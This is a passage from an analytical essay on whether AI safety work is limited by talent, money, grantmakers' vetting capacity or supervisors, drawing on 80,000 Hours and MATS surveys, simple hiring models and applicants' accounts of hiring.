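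For example, suppose that output is proportional to *N*^0.7 × *K*^0.3, where *N* is the number of researchers and *K* is spending on everything else. One more researcher raises output by a fraction of about 0.7/*N*, and $300,000 of other spending raises it by about 0.3 × $300,000/*K*. With 600 researchers and $120 million of other spending, the researcher adds 0.117% and the money adds 0.075%, so the researcher adds about one and a half times as much. If other spending is only $60 million, the same $300,000 adds 0.15%, which is more than the researcher adds. So even with the number of researchers fixed at 600, whether another researcher or more money adds more depends on how much is already spent on everything else. Todd's definition also doesn't specify how much more counts as "much more".

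*Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two example organisations, each with ten people. The first has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. The second has less than $1 million and has had to turn away good applicants because it can't pay them. The first seems to be short of talent, and the second short of money. But the example doesn't include the salary the first organisation offered, and with $5 million a year for ten people it could have offered a lot.

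### Buying people with higher pay

If a 20% raise drew 10% more people into the earlier example's field of 600 researchers paid $300,000 each, the annual wage bill would rise from $180 million to 660 × $360,000 = $237.6 million. The increase is $57.6 million for 60 recruits, or $960,000 per recruit. The recruits would receive only $21.6 million of it, and the other $36 million would go to people who were already there.

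The price of a recruit depends heavily on how many people the rise attracts:

| Increase in staff after a 20% rise | Recruits | Extra cost per year | Cost per recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | $40.3 million | $3.36 million |
| 5% | 30 | $46.8 million | $1.56 million |
| 10% | 60 | $57.6 million | $960,000 |
| 20% | 120 | $79.2 million | $660,000 |

Whether the field in the third row is short of people or of money depends on what else $960,000 could achieve. If a researcher would achieve more than the money would elsewhere, employers should pay it, and if they can't afford to, they are short of money. If the money would do more good elsewhere, they will leave the posts empty and say that they can't find anyone. The 600 people and the response to pay are the same in both cases, so a claim that talent is short is partly a claim about price.

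The claim that talent is the bottleneck also depends on the period considered. The same pay rise might add 2% to the staff this year and 10% after three years, once people in other fields have retrained. The cost per recruit would then fall from $3.36 million a year to $960,000 without any further change in pay. The $3.36 million figure matters much more to a funder who expects powerful AI within five years than to one who expects it in twenty.

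Giving the higher salary only to newcomers would be far cheaper, at $360,000 each. Employers told 80,000 Hours in 2017 that they were reluctant to do this because existing staff would resent it. Fairness may not be the only obstacle. VipulNaik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, started a discussion of why such organisations don't simply pay more, and one commenter argued that a rise for one person would push up other salaries even if everyone were rational and selfish. This could happen if current employees learn from the newcomer's salary how much their employer can pay, and ask for it.

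One employer in the 2017 survey guessed that paying 50% more would raise hiring by about 10%. If that pay rise increased the total staff of 600 by 10%, each recruit would cost $1.95 million a year. That figure is too low, because the guess was about new hires, who are only part of the staff. Another employer said that qualified people "just don't really exist."

*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, a 2019 forum post, makes the opposite case. It suggests that organisations in effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible) generally paid less than comparable nonprofits. If so, many capable people might join for an ordinary salary. On this view, an organisation is short of talent only if it can't hire the people it needs at competitive pay. This test is easy to apply, and it excludes organisations that struggle to hire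 only because they pay too little. It is stricter than Todd's, though, and the competitive rate is hard to determine in a field as small as AI safety. An engineer's alternative may be a job at an AI company that pays several times what a nonprofit can.

Some tasks are hard to buy at any price. Todd's example was a donor who hires ordinary computer scientists to study the dangers of AI, a subject they don't care about. The donor can't easily tell from day to day whether the scientists are making progress, and the scientists may struggle to guess which questions the donor would find important. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The donor can avoid it by hiring only people who share the goal, but there may be few of them at any salary. This is a better argument than simply saying that talent is scarce, but it weakens as the work becomes easier for outsiders to check. A benchmark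 result or a proof is much easier to check than a judgement about which research direction matters.

### Where the claim came from

The claim began as career advice to the whole effective altruism movement. In its early years, the movement emphasized "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. That made sense when money was scarce. In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalled that the organization's staff had started on about £15,000 a year, so an extra $100,000 could have paid four of them. Then Coefficient Giving and other wealthy donors arrived.

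Todd argued in the 2015 essay that the movement had failed to adjust. He expected donations from people who were earning to give to grow about tenfold within a couple of years. He thought Coefficient Giving might eventually give away $8 billion, which would require it to spend well over $400 million a year. He knew of nothing that would increase the supply of people to do the work as quickly. He therefore wanted fewer people to earn to give and more to do research, policy work or management. He saw the campaign against factory farming as the main exception, because it had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers and too little money to hire them.

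The essay discussed AI safety in one paragraph. Elon Musk had recently donated $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Coefficient Giving then added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd also knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to support safety researchers but didn't think there were enough good ones. He thought higher salaries wouldn't help much, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested.

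If $11 million did pay for every good proposal, that is direct evidence that money was not the bottleneck in AI safety in 2015. But the funder decided which proposals were good, and only people who already knew the field existed submitted them. Todd also mentioned funders who held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem. Those funders lacked a convincing research result, which is a different problem from lacking applicants.

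### Asking employers what a hire is worth

Todd suggested measuring the shortage by asking leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) reports the first attempt. Organisations said how large a donation would exactly make up for not hiring their latest recruit. The 12 answers had a median of $307,000 and an average of $505,000.

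80,000 Hours then ran two larger surveys, mostly at an annual meeting of the movement's leaders in Oakland. For 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 38 people responded. They considered a typical recent hire, senior or junior, and gave the sum that would have made up for that person being unavailable to them or anyone else for another three years. A year later, 37 people responded for 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). This time the imagined employee had to stop working for three years. Between 23 and 27 people answered each version of the question, and 80,000 Hours set out the results side by side in 2018:

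| Compensation for losing a hire for three years | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Senior, average | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |
| Senior, 10th to 90th percentile | $0.5–19 million | $0.38–20 million |
| Junior, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior, average | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| Junior, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000–1 million | $60,000–3.2 million |

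These sums are large compared with the salaries, and people quoted them widely. The senior median tripled between the two years while the senior average fell, although 80,000 Hours called the two years' answers very similar. When about 25 people give answers that differ by a factor of 50, the median can move a lot if a few people change their minds or different people attend.

The same leaders rated how much each constraint held their organisation back, on a scale from 0 to 4. Talent averaged 2.5 in 2017 and 2.8 in 2018, while funding averaged 1.2 and 1.5. The gap was smaller on another 2017 question, where the median respondent thought that doubling the organisation's funding would let it do 28% more good, and that doubling its pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, would let it do 40% more. If output rises as a power of each input, these answers imply exponents of about 0.36 for funding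 and 0.49 for applicants. Applicants still matter more, but not by enough to justify treating money as unimportant. An organisation can't choose between the two on these figures alone, because nobody knows what it costs to double a pool of applicants.

### Why the answers mislead

The question compares a person's value with donations to one organisation, so a high answer can mean the person is very valuable or the organisation has little use for more money. Suppose an employee adds 10 units of good over three years. At an organisation where each extra $1 million adds 10 units, the right answer is $1 million. If the organisation can already raise whatever it needs, an extra $1 million might add only 2 units, and the right answer for the same employee would be $5 million. 80,000 Hours accepted in a 2019 article, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, that easy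 fundraising might explain some of the figures. In theory, respondents should have considered passing the money on to someone who needed it more, but the question didn't prompt them to.

The question was also about keeping someone the organisation had already found, trained and learned to trust. Replacing that person takes months of senior staff time and may fail, so a current employee is worth more than one more applicant. Someone deciding whether to enter the field needs to know the value of one more applicant, which could be much lower.

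Because managers' time is valuable, small differences in what people produce can become large differences in their net value to an employer. In an example from 80,000 Hours, three possible recruits would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 worth of work a year, and each would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. Their net contributions are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the organisation. An employer could therefore value its latest recruit very highly and still be right not to hire the next candidate.

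The respondents may also have been wrong. Most seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question, some had probably seen the previous year's results, and leaders have an incentive to think highly of their own staff. In 2017, many people answered one of the harder questions with 1/*x* when they meant *x*. Some answers could also have been too low because a leader felt uncomfortable naming a large sum, or forgot that a junior employee may become a manager who can hire others.

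Sums in the millions can be plausible. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, then had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to the charities it recommended, or about $4 million per employee. Someone who improved those recommendations by a few percent could be worth a great deal. But this reasoning applies to an organisation that directs other people's money, and there is no comparable figure for an AI alignment researcher.

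80,000 Hours concluded that job seekers, funders and employers shouldn't rely on the exact numbers. One forum critic of the article wanted the question dropped altogether because it needed so much explanation and told people so little. Organisations kept asking versions of it. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked 25 attendees of another leaders' meeting how valuable different kinds of hire were. Since 2024, interviewers in AI safety have focused more on which kinds of worker employers can't find.

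### Effective altruism or AI safety?

Only five of the 37 respondents in 2018 worked at organisations devoted to AI: OpenAI, DeepMind, AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment research group. A few more, at places such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, may have studied AI among other subjects. Most worked on charity evaluation, animal welfare, career advice, grantmaking or running the movement itself. The headline sums would therefore be weak evidence about AI safety even if the question had no problems.

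*EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a forum post from May 2018, likewise distinguishes between causes. It describes earning to give as a very good choice for people who think poverty matters most, but says people who put animals first might do better to look for ways to use their skills. Todd had thought even international development was at least as short of certain people as of money. The two sides disagreed less about AI safety, where both thought people were scarcer than money.

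80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2018 how much Coefficient Giving should pay to add one person to the community who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the 10th to 90th percentile range was $350,000 to $8.2 million.

This sum isn't comparable with the others, because it covers a whole career instead of three years, but the difference may be smaller than it sounds. Leaders also said, in effect, that one recruit now was worth two in two years' time, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. At that rate, the first three years account for 64% of the value of a very long career (1 − 1/1.41³), so $2.5 million would correspond to about $1.6 million for three years. However, 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the 41% figure, and the respondents may have had very different ideas about what Coefficient Giving would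 otherwise do with the money.

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) corrected nine misconceptions, and took some of the blame for them. The most important correction was that fields lack particular skills and hardly ever lack talent in general. For work on AI, 80,000 Hours listed four kinds of people:

- machine-learning researchers who understand safety, especially those able to open up new areas of research
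- operations staff who can run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 people, or an academic institute
- strategy and policy researchers who can bring order to confused new questions
- people with the expertise and standing to take influential government jobs, who also know and care about the issue

Each of these needs an unusual combination of skills, so organisations can be short of people and still reject many applicants. A typical hiring process accepts 1% to 10% of applicants. Even an organisation three times as keen to hire as usual would accept only 3% to 30%, so it would still reject most of them. 80,000 Hours concluded that a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help.

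An organisation can also be limited by both money and talent, or by neither. It can be short of both if it has a simple plan and needs many rare, expensive specialists. Several organisations in the 2018 survey reported that neither held them back much. They may have lacked managers, or ideas about what to do next.

80,000 Hours also repeated its case against relying on higher pay. If ten people earn the same salary and everyone gets 10% more to attract an eleventh, the wage bill rises from 10 to 12.1 of the old salaries. The eleventh person therefore costs about twice the old salary. That is far less than the $960,000 recruit above, because this example assumes that higher pay attracts people much more easily. 80,000 Hours still thought that employers with a serious shortage should consider raising pay.

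It gave another definition, under which an organisation is short of talent if someone who could get a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. The problem, described in a footnote, is that this depends partly on how much the person could earn elsewhere. In the footnote's example, one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another, equally well funded, needs a community organiser. Each hire would do the same amount of good, but the organiser could earn much less elsewhere and so has less to donate. The definition therefore counts the second organisation as shorter of talent, although its need is no greater. The same problem arises in alignment research, where a strong engineer could donate far more than a mathematician with few job prospects outside universities.

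### Rejected applicants and overworked grantmakers

Talk of talent gaps had encouraged people to apply for jobs that few of them could get. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous forum post from 2019, describes 20 applications that led to no offers and took seven to eight weeks of full-time work. One of them, to a research scholars programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours. The applicant took the message to be that the movement needed people, followed by "Not you. You suck." The applicant had ranked 16th out of around 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying.

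The post isn't evidence about alignment research jobs, because all 20 applications were for other roles, in areas such as research management, grantmaking, biosecurity and operations. Only 15 ended in rejection. The applicant abandoned three others, and two were speculative approaches, one of which led to an interview before the organisation decided not to hire anyone. If the decisions were independent, an applicant with a 10% chance each time would fail all 15 about 21% of the time, and one with a 5% chance would fail all 15 about 46% of the time. A capable person could easily have had this experience, which is a good reason for employers to publish their acceptance rates.

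80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018) estimates that the organisations that valued their recruits so highly had made something like 30 to 50 hires over the previous year. 80,000 Hours said it hadn't hired more people because it followed the usual advice to new projects, which is to hire slowly and only when confident, since a team that grows too quickly is hard to coordinate.

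In March 2019, the anonymous post *EA is vetting-constrained* argued that the bottleneck was grantmakers' capacity to assess projects, rather than talent or money. It said that donors had billions of dollars and that plenty of talented people couldn't find work. The author estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could have used the money to employ those people, but grantmakers didn't have time to assess them. One start-up had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

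This adds a third input to the model at the start of this section. Let *V* be the number of researchers whose plans grantmakers have time to assess and approve. The number of researchers at work is now the smallest of *N*, *B* ÷ $300,000 and *V*. With 1,200 suitable researchers, a budget of $300 million and a *V* of 500, only 500 people work, $150 million goes unspent and 700 people look for jobs. Neither more money nor more researchers would help, but a grantmaker who could assess another 50 people would add 50 person-years of research. A field can have unspent money and rejected applicants at the same time, and may still need both in the longer run.

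The grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. The manager of a fund for projects that support the movement said vetting wasn't the fund's problem. It had received fewer applications than expected, approved about a quarter of them, and found about half clearly not good enough. A year later it still received only about 12 per round. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought the easy grants had already been made, and that each new one took more work because the idea was vague or the team inexperienced. Someone else thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior experts, whom grantmakers consult about technical proposals. For alignment proposals, those experts would include some of the people who supervise junior researchers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, has since applied the vetting argument to AI safety.

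This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about how high grantmakers should set the bar. The 2019 author thought they set it too high. A lower bar would raise *N*, since "suitable" means good enough for whoever is paying, and each proposal would need less checking. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, but couldn't easily explain why.

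## What do employers say they lack, and why do they reject so many applicants?

MATS has twice asked employers which kinds of people they lack, without using the hypothetical sums of money that made older surveys hard to interpret. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, lasting from half an hour to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. They found that the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate" and applied mostly to medium-sized organisations.

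### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The interviewers sorted workers into three types, though few experienced people fit only one. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Connectors come up with new research directions, usually by linking theoretical ideas to experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do some research, but are most useful as managers or communicators who make other people more productive. The study's main example of an Iterator is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of experimental projects, and Paul Christiano is one of its examples of a Connector.

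| Employer in 2024 | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to work through it. Most small organisations existed to pursue one founder's idea, so they had little use for a second person with their own research agenda. One interviewee complained that many of the "idea guys" "don't actually have very good ideas". As organisations approached 20 staff, they needed Amplifiers to help manage people and projects. Several wanted a manager with a strong research vision, but noticed that people with one tended to be worse at compromise, so they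 prioritised people skills.

Most employers would still have made an exception for a Connector with a strong record. There was little demand for inexperienced Connectors, yet many were applying to MATS. This is bad news for mathematicians and physicists who hope an original idea about alignment will get them a first job.

The study suggests that parts of the field lacked money as well as people. It described the smallest organisations as generally constrained by funding. Funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals on a few existing lines of research and fewer speculative new agendas. So some capable people were going without grants because they disagreed with funders about what was worth studying.

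One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviewers deliberately said little about founding new organisations, so their results are weak evidence about demand for people who might start one.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team thought the study underrated managers. That team considered a manager its most important hire because management capacity was likely to limit its growth. yams replied that this didn't conflict with the findings, since one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. Many interviewees had said things like "I want 50 more iterators", with 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. An employer can therefore want five times as many Iterators as managers and still gain more from hiring a manager next.

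### Too few supervisors

By late 2025, the shortage of supervisors had become the main finding. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, among others. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations couldn't take on and develop them all. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality drops, and extra funding doesn't change that immediately.

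According to MATS, employers therefore hire people who need very little supervision, and they trust their own experience working with a candidate, or a reference from somebody they know, more than credentials, interviews or publications. A professor's letter counts for little because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers also want research taste, which is hard to teach or to see in an application. Some said a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

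Supervision did not explain every rejection. Some large organisations clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits prevented it. AI companies also separated safety research from putting safety methods into products. Engineers who do the product work have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. People can't practise this outside the companies, which mostly fill such posts with engineers they already employ. A fellow with good research papers may therefore be unqualified for many safety jobs at an AI company.

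The report is useful evidence, but MATS calls it a synthesis of impressions and doesn't report how many of the 23 people named supervision as a problem. MATS also chose the organisations, and one person conducted the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS is a fellowship, so it benefits if readers believe that fellowships and mentors' references are important, and the report ends with a request for donations. But MATS also trains juniors, so a surplus of them is awkward for it to report, which makes that finding more credible.

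When a reader asked how well the 2024 study's predictions had held up, Teichman said nobody had formally checked, but the three types still seemed useful. Companies still wanted Iterators in late 2025, though they expected AI to take over much of what Iterators do.

Job adverts give a partial check that doesn't depend on interviews. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small, its author is little known, and many organisations fill senior posts without advertising them. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if employers lacked people who can work without supervision.

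### Managers, operations staff and security specialists

Senior managers and operations staff may be harder to find than researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that in two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, the hardest posts to fill were senior ones such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and programme manager. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey in which Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 people who run organisations in the field whom they planned to hire, how people could gain the necessary skills, and which qualities were hardest to find.

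*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of the published evidence on hiring, reaches a similar conclusion. It identifies research managers as particularly hard to find, and adds that they don't need to be great researchers to be great at the job. Research managers set goals with researchers, plan projects, review drafts and help people who are stuck. They need to understand the research, though less deeply than the people doing it. A physicist who has run a laboratory group may be better suited to this job than to an entry-level Iterator post.

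Operations jobs vary widely in what they require. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. It is harder to find people to run a fellowship or recruit researchers, because they have to judge which projects and candidates matter. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says employers usually have to choose between junior people who share the organisation's aims and experienced people who don't. Openings for these generalist roles can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

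One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than good researchers because fewer candidates are interested. Research gets more recognition and often better pay, and most fellowships train researchers. This will probably leave the field short of managers, even if plenty of people could manage well.

Pay could explain part of this shortage. 80,000 Hours says salaries at AI safety organisations are often good by nonprofit standards, but experienced managers might earn more elsewhere. An organisation that could hire a good chief operating officer at the market rate but doesn't offer it is, by the definitions in the previous section, short of money or unwilling to spend it. None of the published surveys seems to distinguish this problem from a lack of candidates.

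Job adverts provide some evidence about the need for security specialists. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses adverts for AI safety and security work that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nearly half of the posts at AI companies called for information-security skills, yet very few programmes train people in AI security. The figure covers only jobs that 80,000 Hours chose to list, so the share among all jobs at these companies may differ. It also doesn't show how quickly the companies filled the posts, so they may advertise many security jobs without having trouble filling them.

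The claim that managers are scarcer than researchers therefore has reasonable support, but much of it comes from the same few people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, written by someone who had been around AI safety for only four months, warns that it relies heavily on MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd. It suggests that the field may also lack leaders and founders, but reports no solid data on either. A shortage of leaders is especially hard to see because a researcher may reluctantly replace a departing director, which fills the vacancy even if a good researcher becomes a poor director.

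### How a shortage of supervisors creates a surplus of juniors

Suppose a field has 100 supervisors and each can direct three juniors. It has 300 junior posts, however many people apply. If juniors stay for three years, about 100 posts fall vacant each year. If half of the 100 leavers become supervisors, they can direct 150 more juniors between them, so the field has 250 openings in all. Around 2,000 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026. Even if nobody else applied, seven out of eight would not get a post.

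This invented field employs 400 people. A field of 1,000 with the same proportions would have 250 supervisors and 625 openings a year, or about one for every three fellows. That calculation is optimistic because it implies that the field grows by 50% a year, while McAleese estimates 21%. If only one leaver in five became a supervisor, growth would be close to his estimate, and the field of 1,000 would have 400 openings a year, or one for every five fellows.

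In general, if *S* supervisors direct *k* juniors each, juniors stay for *T* years, and a fraction *p* of the leavers become supervisors, the number of openings per year is

(*Sk*/*T*) × (1 + *kp*).

The table gives the result for 100 supervisors and juniors who stay for three years.

| Juniors per supervisor | One leaver in five becomes a supervisor | Half become supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 | 250 |
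| 5 | 333 | 583 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The number of juniors per supervisor matters so much because it affects both existing and new supervisors. If each supervisor took ten juniors and half the leavers became supervisors, 100 supervisors would have an opening for every fellow. But nobody has shown that a senior researcher can direct ten newcomers well. The figure of 5 to 10 from yams was for managers, who don't necessarily choose the research questions. Some employers have split the job for this reason. Google DeepMind, for example, has both people managers and research leads. If the managers handle planning, feedback and personnel problems, each lead may be able to guide more juniors. This is probably why a shortage of managers can matter so much to people who will never apply to be one.

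Growth also takes money. In the first version of the example, the field grows from 400 people to 600 in a year, which would cost another $60 million a year at the $300,000 per person used in the previous section. Without that money, the field couldn't hire people for the new supervisors to supervise. The model therefore shows how a shortage of supervisors can limit a field's growth, but it doesn't show that money is plentiful.

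Recruiting one more supervisor from outside the field creates three junior posts immediately. Recruiting one more junior creates none at first, but three years later that junior has a one-in-two chance of becoming a supervisor, which on average would create 1.5 junior posts. The employer who trained them may not benefit, because the new supervisor can leave for another organisation. Each employer therefore has a reason to wait for people who are already trained, even though somebody has to train them. Funders could reduce this problem by paying organisations specifically to train juniors.

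These numbers are hard to reconcile with the success rates that fellowships publish. MATS reported that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 were working in AI safety. If the same share of 2,000 fellows found such work, they would need 1,600 jobs, which is probably more than the whole technical field had in late 2025. Most fellowships probably place a much smaller share of their fellows than MATS does. The counts also probably miss many jobs, and "working in AI safety" likely includes people who moved on to another fellowship or a temporary grant.

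### How many of the best applicants get in?

Supervision limits how many people get in, but employers also have to guess who will do well. Suppose that 2,000 people apply for 40 places, and that their assessment scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their later performance. If both follow a normal distribution, employers accept only about 7 of the 40 applicants who would have performed best and reject the other 33.

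The assessment is still far better than a lottery, which would admit, on average, fewer than one of the best 40 applicants. The people the assessment admits would perform, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants, which is better than almost 90% of applicants. An employer can therefore be happy with its recruits and conclude that the process works, because it never sees how the 33 top applicants it rejected would have performed.

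If the correlation were 0.7, the share of the best applicants who get in would rise from 17% to 31%. This helps explain why employers value references from people they trust. A mentor who has worked with somebody for months may predict their performance much better than a test can. But references favour people who already know someone in the field. An excellent applicant without such contacts has to rely on weaker evidence, such as test results, and may also seem riskier to an employer who has little time to correct a mistake.

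### The applicants' case

Applicants can reasonably doubt that the shortage is real. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations with money reject so many people with excellent credentials if their work is so urgent. Nick argued that technology companies that really needed staff during the pandemic hired quickly and trained people who didn't fit perfectly. If organisations can wait for someone who needs no training, they may already have enough applicants. If management is the problem, funders should be spending more on middle managers and training.

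Others in the same discussion were more concerned about misleading advice. One compared the field to a restaurant that advertises its tacos across the city and runs out after the first 50 customers. The advertisement is true, but people who crossed town for nothing may not come back. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, which is about the wider effective altruism movement, proposed dropping both the claim that the movement is talent-constrained and the advice to apply without meeting the criteria. It suggested telling applicants with doubts, "save yourself the trouble; our inbox will be full by lunch".

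Interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety show how demanding the hiring process can be. They had worked for about 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and health. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial. Seven of the 18 eventually felt unable to keep pursuing the move. Most of the group came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented.

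The same set of interviews included seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One employer regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to do the job. If that is typical, most rejections are weak evidence that the applicant couldn't have done the work. But a CV can be a poor guide to ability. Another employer found that people with impressive CVs in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled.

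Many of the complaints are about "context", the field's term for knowing its arguments, organisations and priorities. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* suggests that people with the right skills may be missing out because they lack this knowledge and cultural fit, or fail to demonstrate them. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* argues that this is a poor reason to reject someone who can run an organisation. It says good senior managers rarely have time for long reading lists or a six-week course, and mostly change jobs when somebody recruits them. It recommends that employers seek out people with management skills, check that they care about the mission, hire them, and let them learn about the field on the job.

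Having to relocate makes this harder. One commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) asked for programmes that don't require people to move away for months at a time. Moving away for that long is usually easier for a single 23-year-old than for a manager with children at school.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders exist outside AI safety, apart from organisers of effective altruism groups. When one reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to search for, because their job titles probably don't include "fieldbuilding". Another reader still found the claim astounding, and pointed to the environmental, labour, religious and health movements. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, is about 130 years old and has chapters in every state. If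 job titles are the main obstacle, a good recruiter could probably find these people anyway.

### What employers say in reply

Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, gave Nick two reasons for the gap between the advice and the job market. Many applicants have excellent credentials but lack the knowledge or combination of skills that a post requires. And a cause can need more people even if its organisations can't yet manage them. Nick accepted that growing is hard, but answered that the bottleneck is then management and organisational design, which money could help with. The employers MATS interviewed largely agree with him on this point.

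Large companies are also a poor guide to how much risk a small organisation can take. One participant quoted a Google executive who said in 2013 that the company hired for ability before expertise. Another replied that Google then had nearly 50,000 employees and could tolerate some hiring mistakes. In an organisation of ten, one bad hire is a tenth of the staff and may take up most of one manager's time. Another reply was that an organisation should grow only while each new person achieves more than the same money would achieve elsewhere, even if other qualified people want to join.

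80,000 Hours gives three reasons for requiring context in senior posts. A senior manager often has to make decisions for the organisation's leaders, and an organisation that expects an AI catastrophe within ten years will budget and take risks differently from an ordinary nonprofit. People also do better work when they share their organisation's aims, and busy staff are reluctant to spend time teaching the subject. These reasons are stronger for a chief of staff than for someone who sets up IT systems, and 80,000 Hours says employers usually ask for less context when a job is narrowly defined.

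It also describes a "chicken and egg" problem. Employers want proof that candidates can make good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to make any. Some organisations respond by promoting junior staff who already understand the work. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders.

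### Is the bar too high?

The supervision argument justifies turning away many capable juniors, since lowering the bar would change who got the 300 posts but wouldn't add any. It can't justify leaving places empty, though, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, from its author's unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. The programmes may be right that the next applicant wouldn't have benefited, but with selection as unreliable as in the example above, they should often be unsure of that.

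Employers could also ask less of applicants. Suppose an employer hires the highest scorer, and the correlation between scores and job performance is again 0.5. With 300 applicants, the recruit would on average perform about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and with a random 30 of them, about 1.0. That difference is noticeable, so a participant in the discussion that Nick started went too far in claiming that the best applicants wouldn't be noticeably worse if only a tenth as many people applied. But at four hours per application, the other 270 people spend 1,080 hours applying, about half a year of full-time work. The employer gets the better recruit and the applicants put in nearly all of the extra time, so employers have little reason to keep their forms short.

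Waiting for a better candidate can make sense even when the work is urgent. Suppose a good recruit adds one unit of value a year, a bad one subtracts one unit a year by taking up other people's time, and today's best candidate has a 60% chance of being good. Over three years, hiring that person adds 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 units on average. If a candidate with an 80% chance would be available in six months, waiting adds 2.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.5 units over the same period, so the employer should wait.

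The answer changes if the employer can end a bad appointment after three months. Today's candidate works out 60% of the time, which adds 1.8 units on average, while failed trials lose an average of 0.1. The employer also has a 40% chance of hiring the better candidate at six months, which adds another 0.6. The total is 2.3 units, so it is better to hire now than to wait. Some employers told MATS that they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, though they would get less research from the trials. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contract work is an underused, low-risk way to test a candidate. But experienced managers, whom employers say they need most, often can't leave their current job for a month to do a trial.

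The criticism is most persuasive for those managers. Employers who reject juniors because they lack supervisors can't give the same reason for rejecting people who could supervise. Whether these managers are worth hiring depends largely on how much time it takes to teach them what they need to know. If a director spent 100 hours explaining the field to a new manager who then saved the director ten hours a week, the director would recover the time in ten weeks. If the manager never understood the organisation's priorities, the director would have to check every important decision and might save nothing. Some employers have probably hired a manager like that and may now be too cautious as a result. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of managers from outside AI safety with those who came up through it, so both sides are arguing mostly from anecdotes.

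## How much money is there, and what stops it from being spent?

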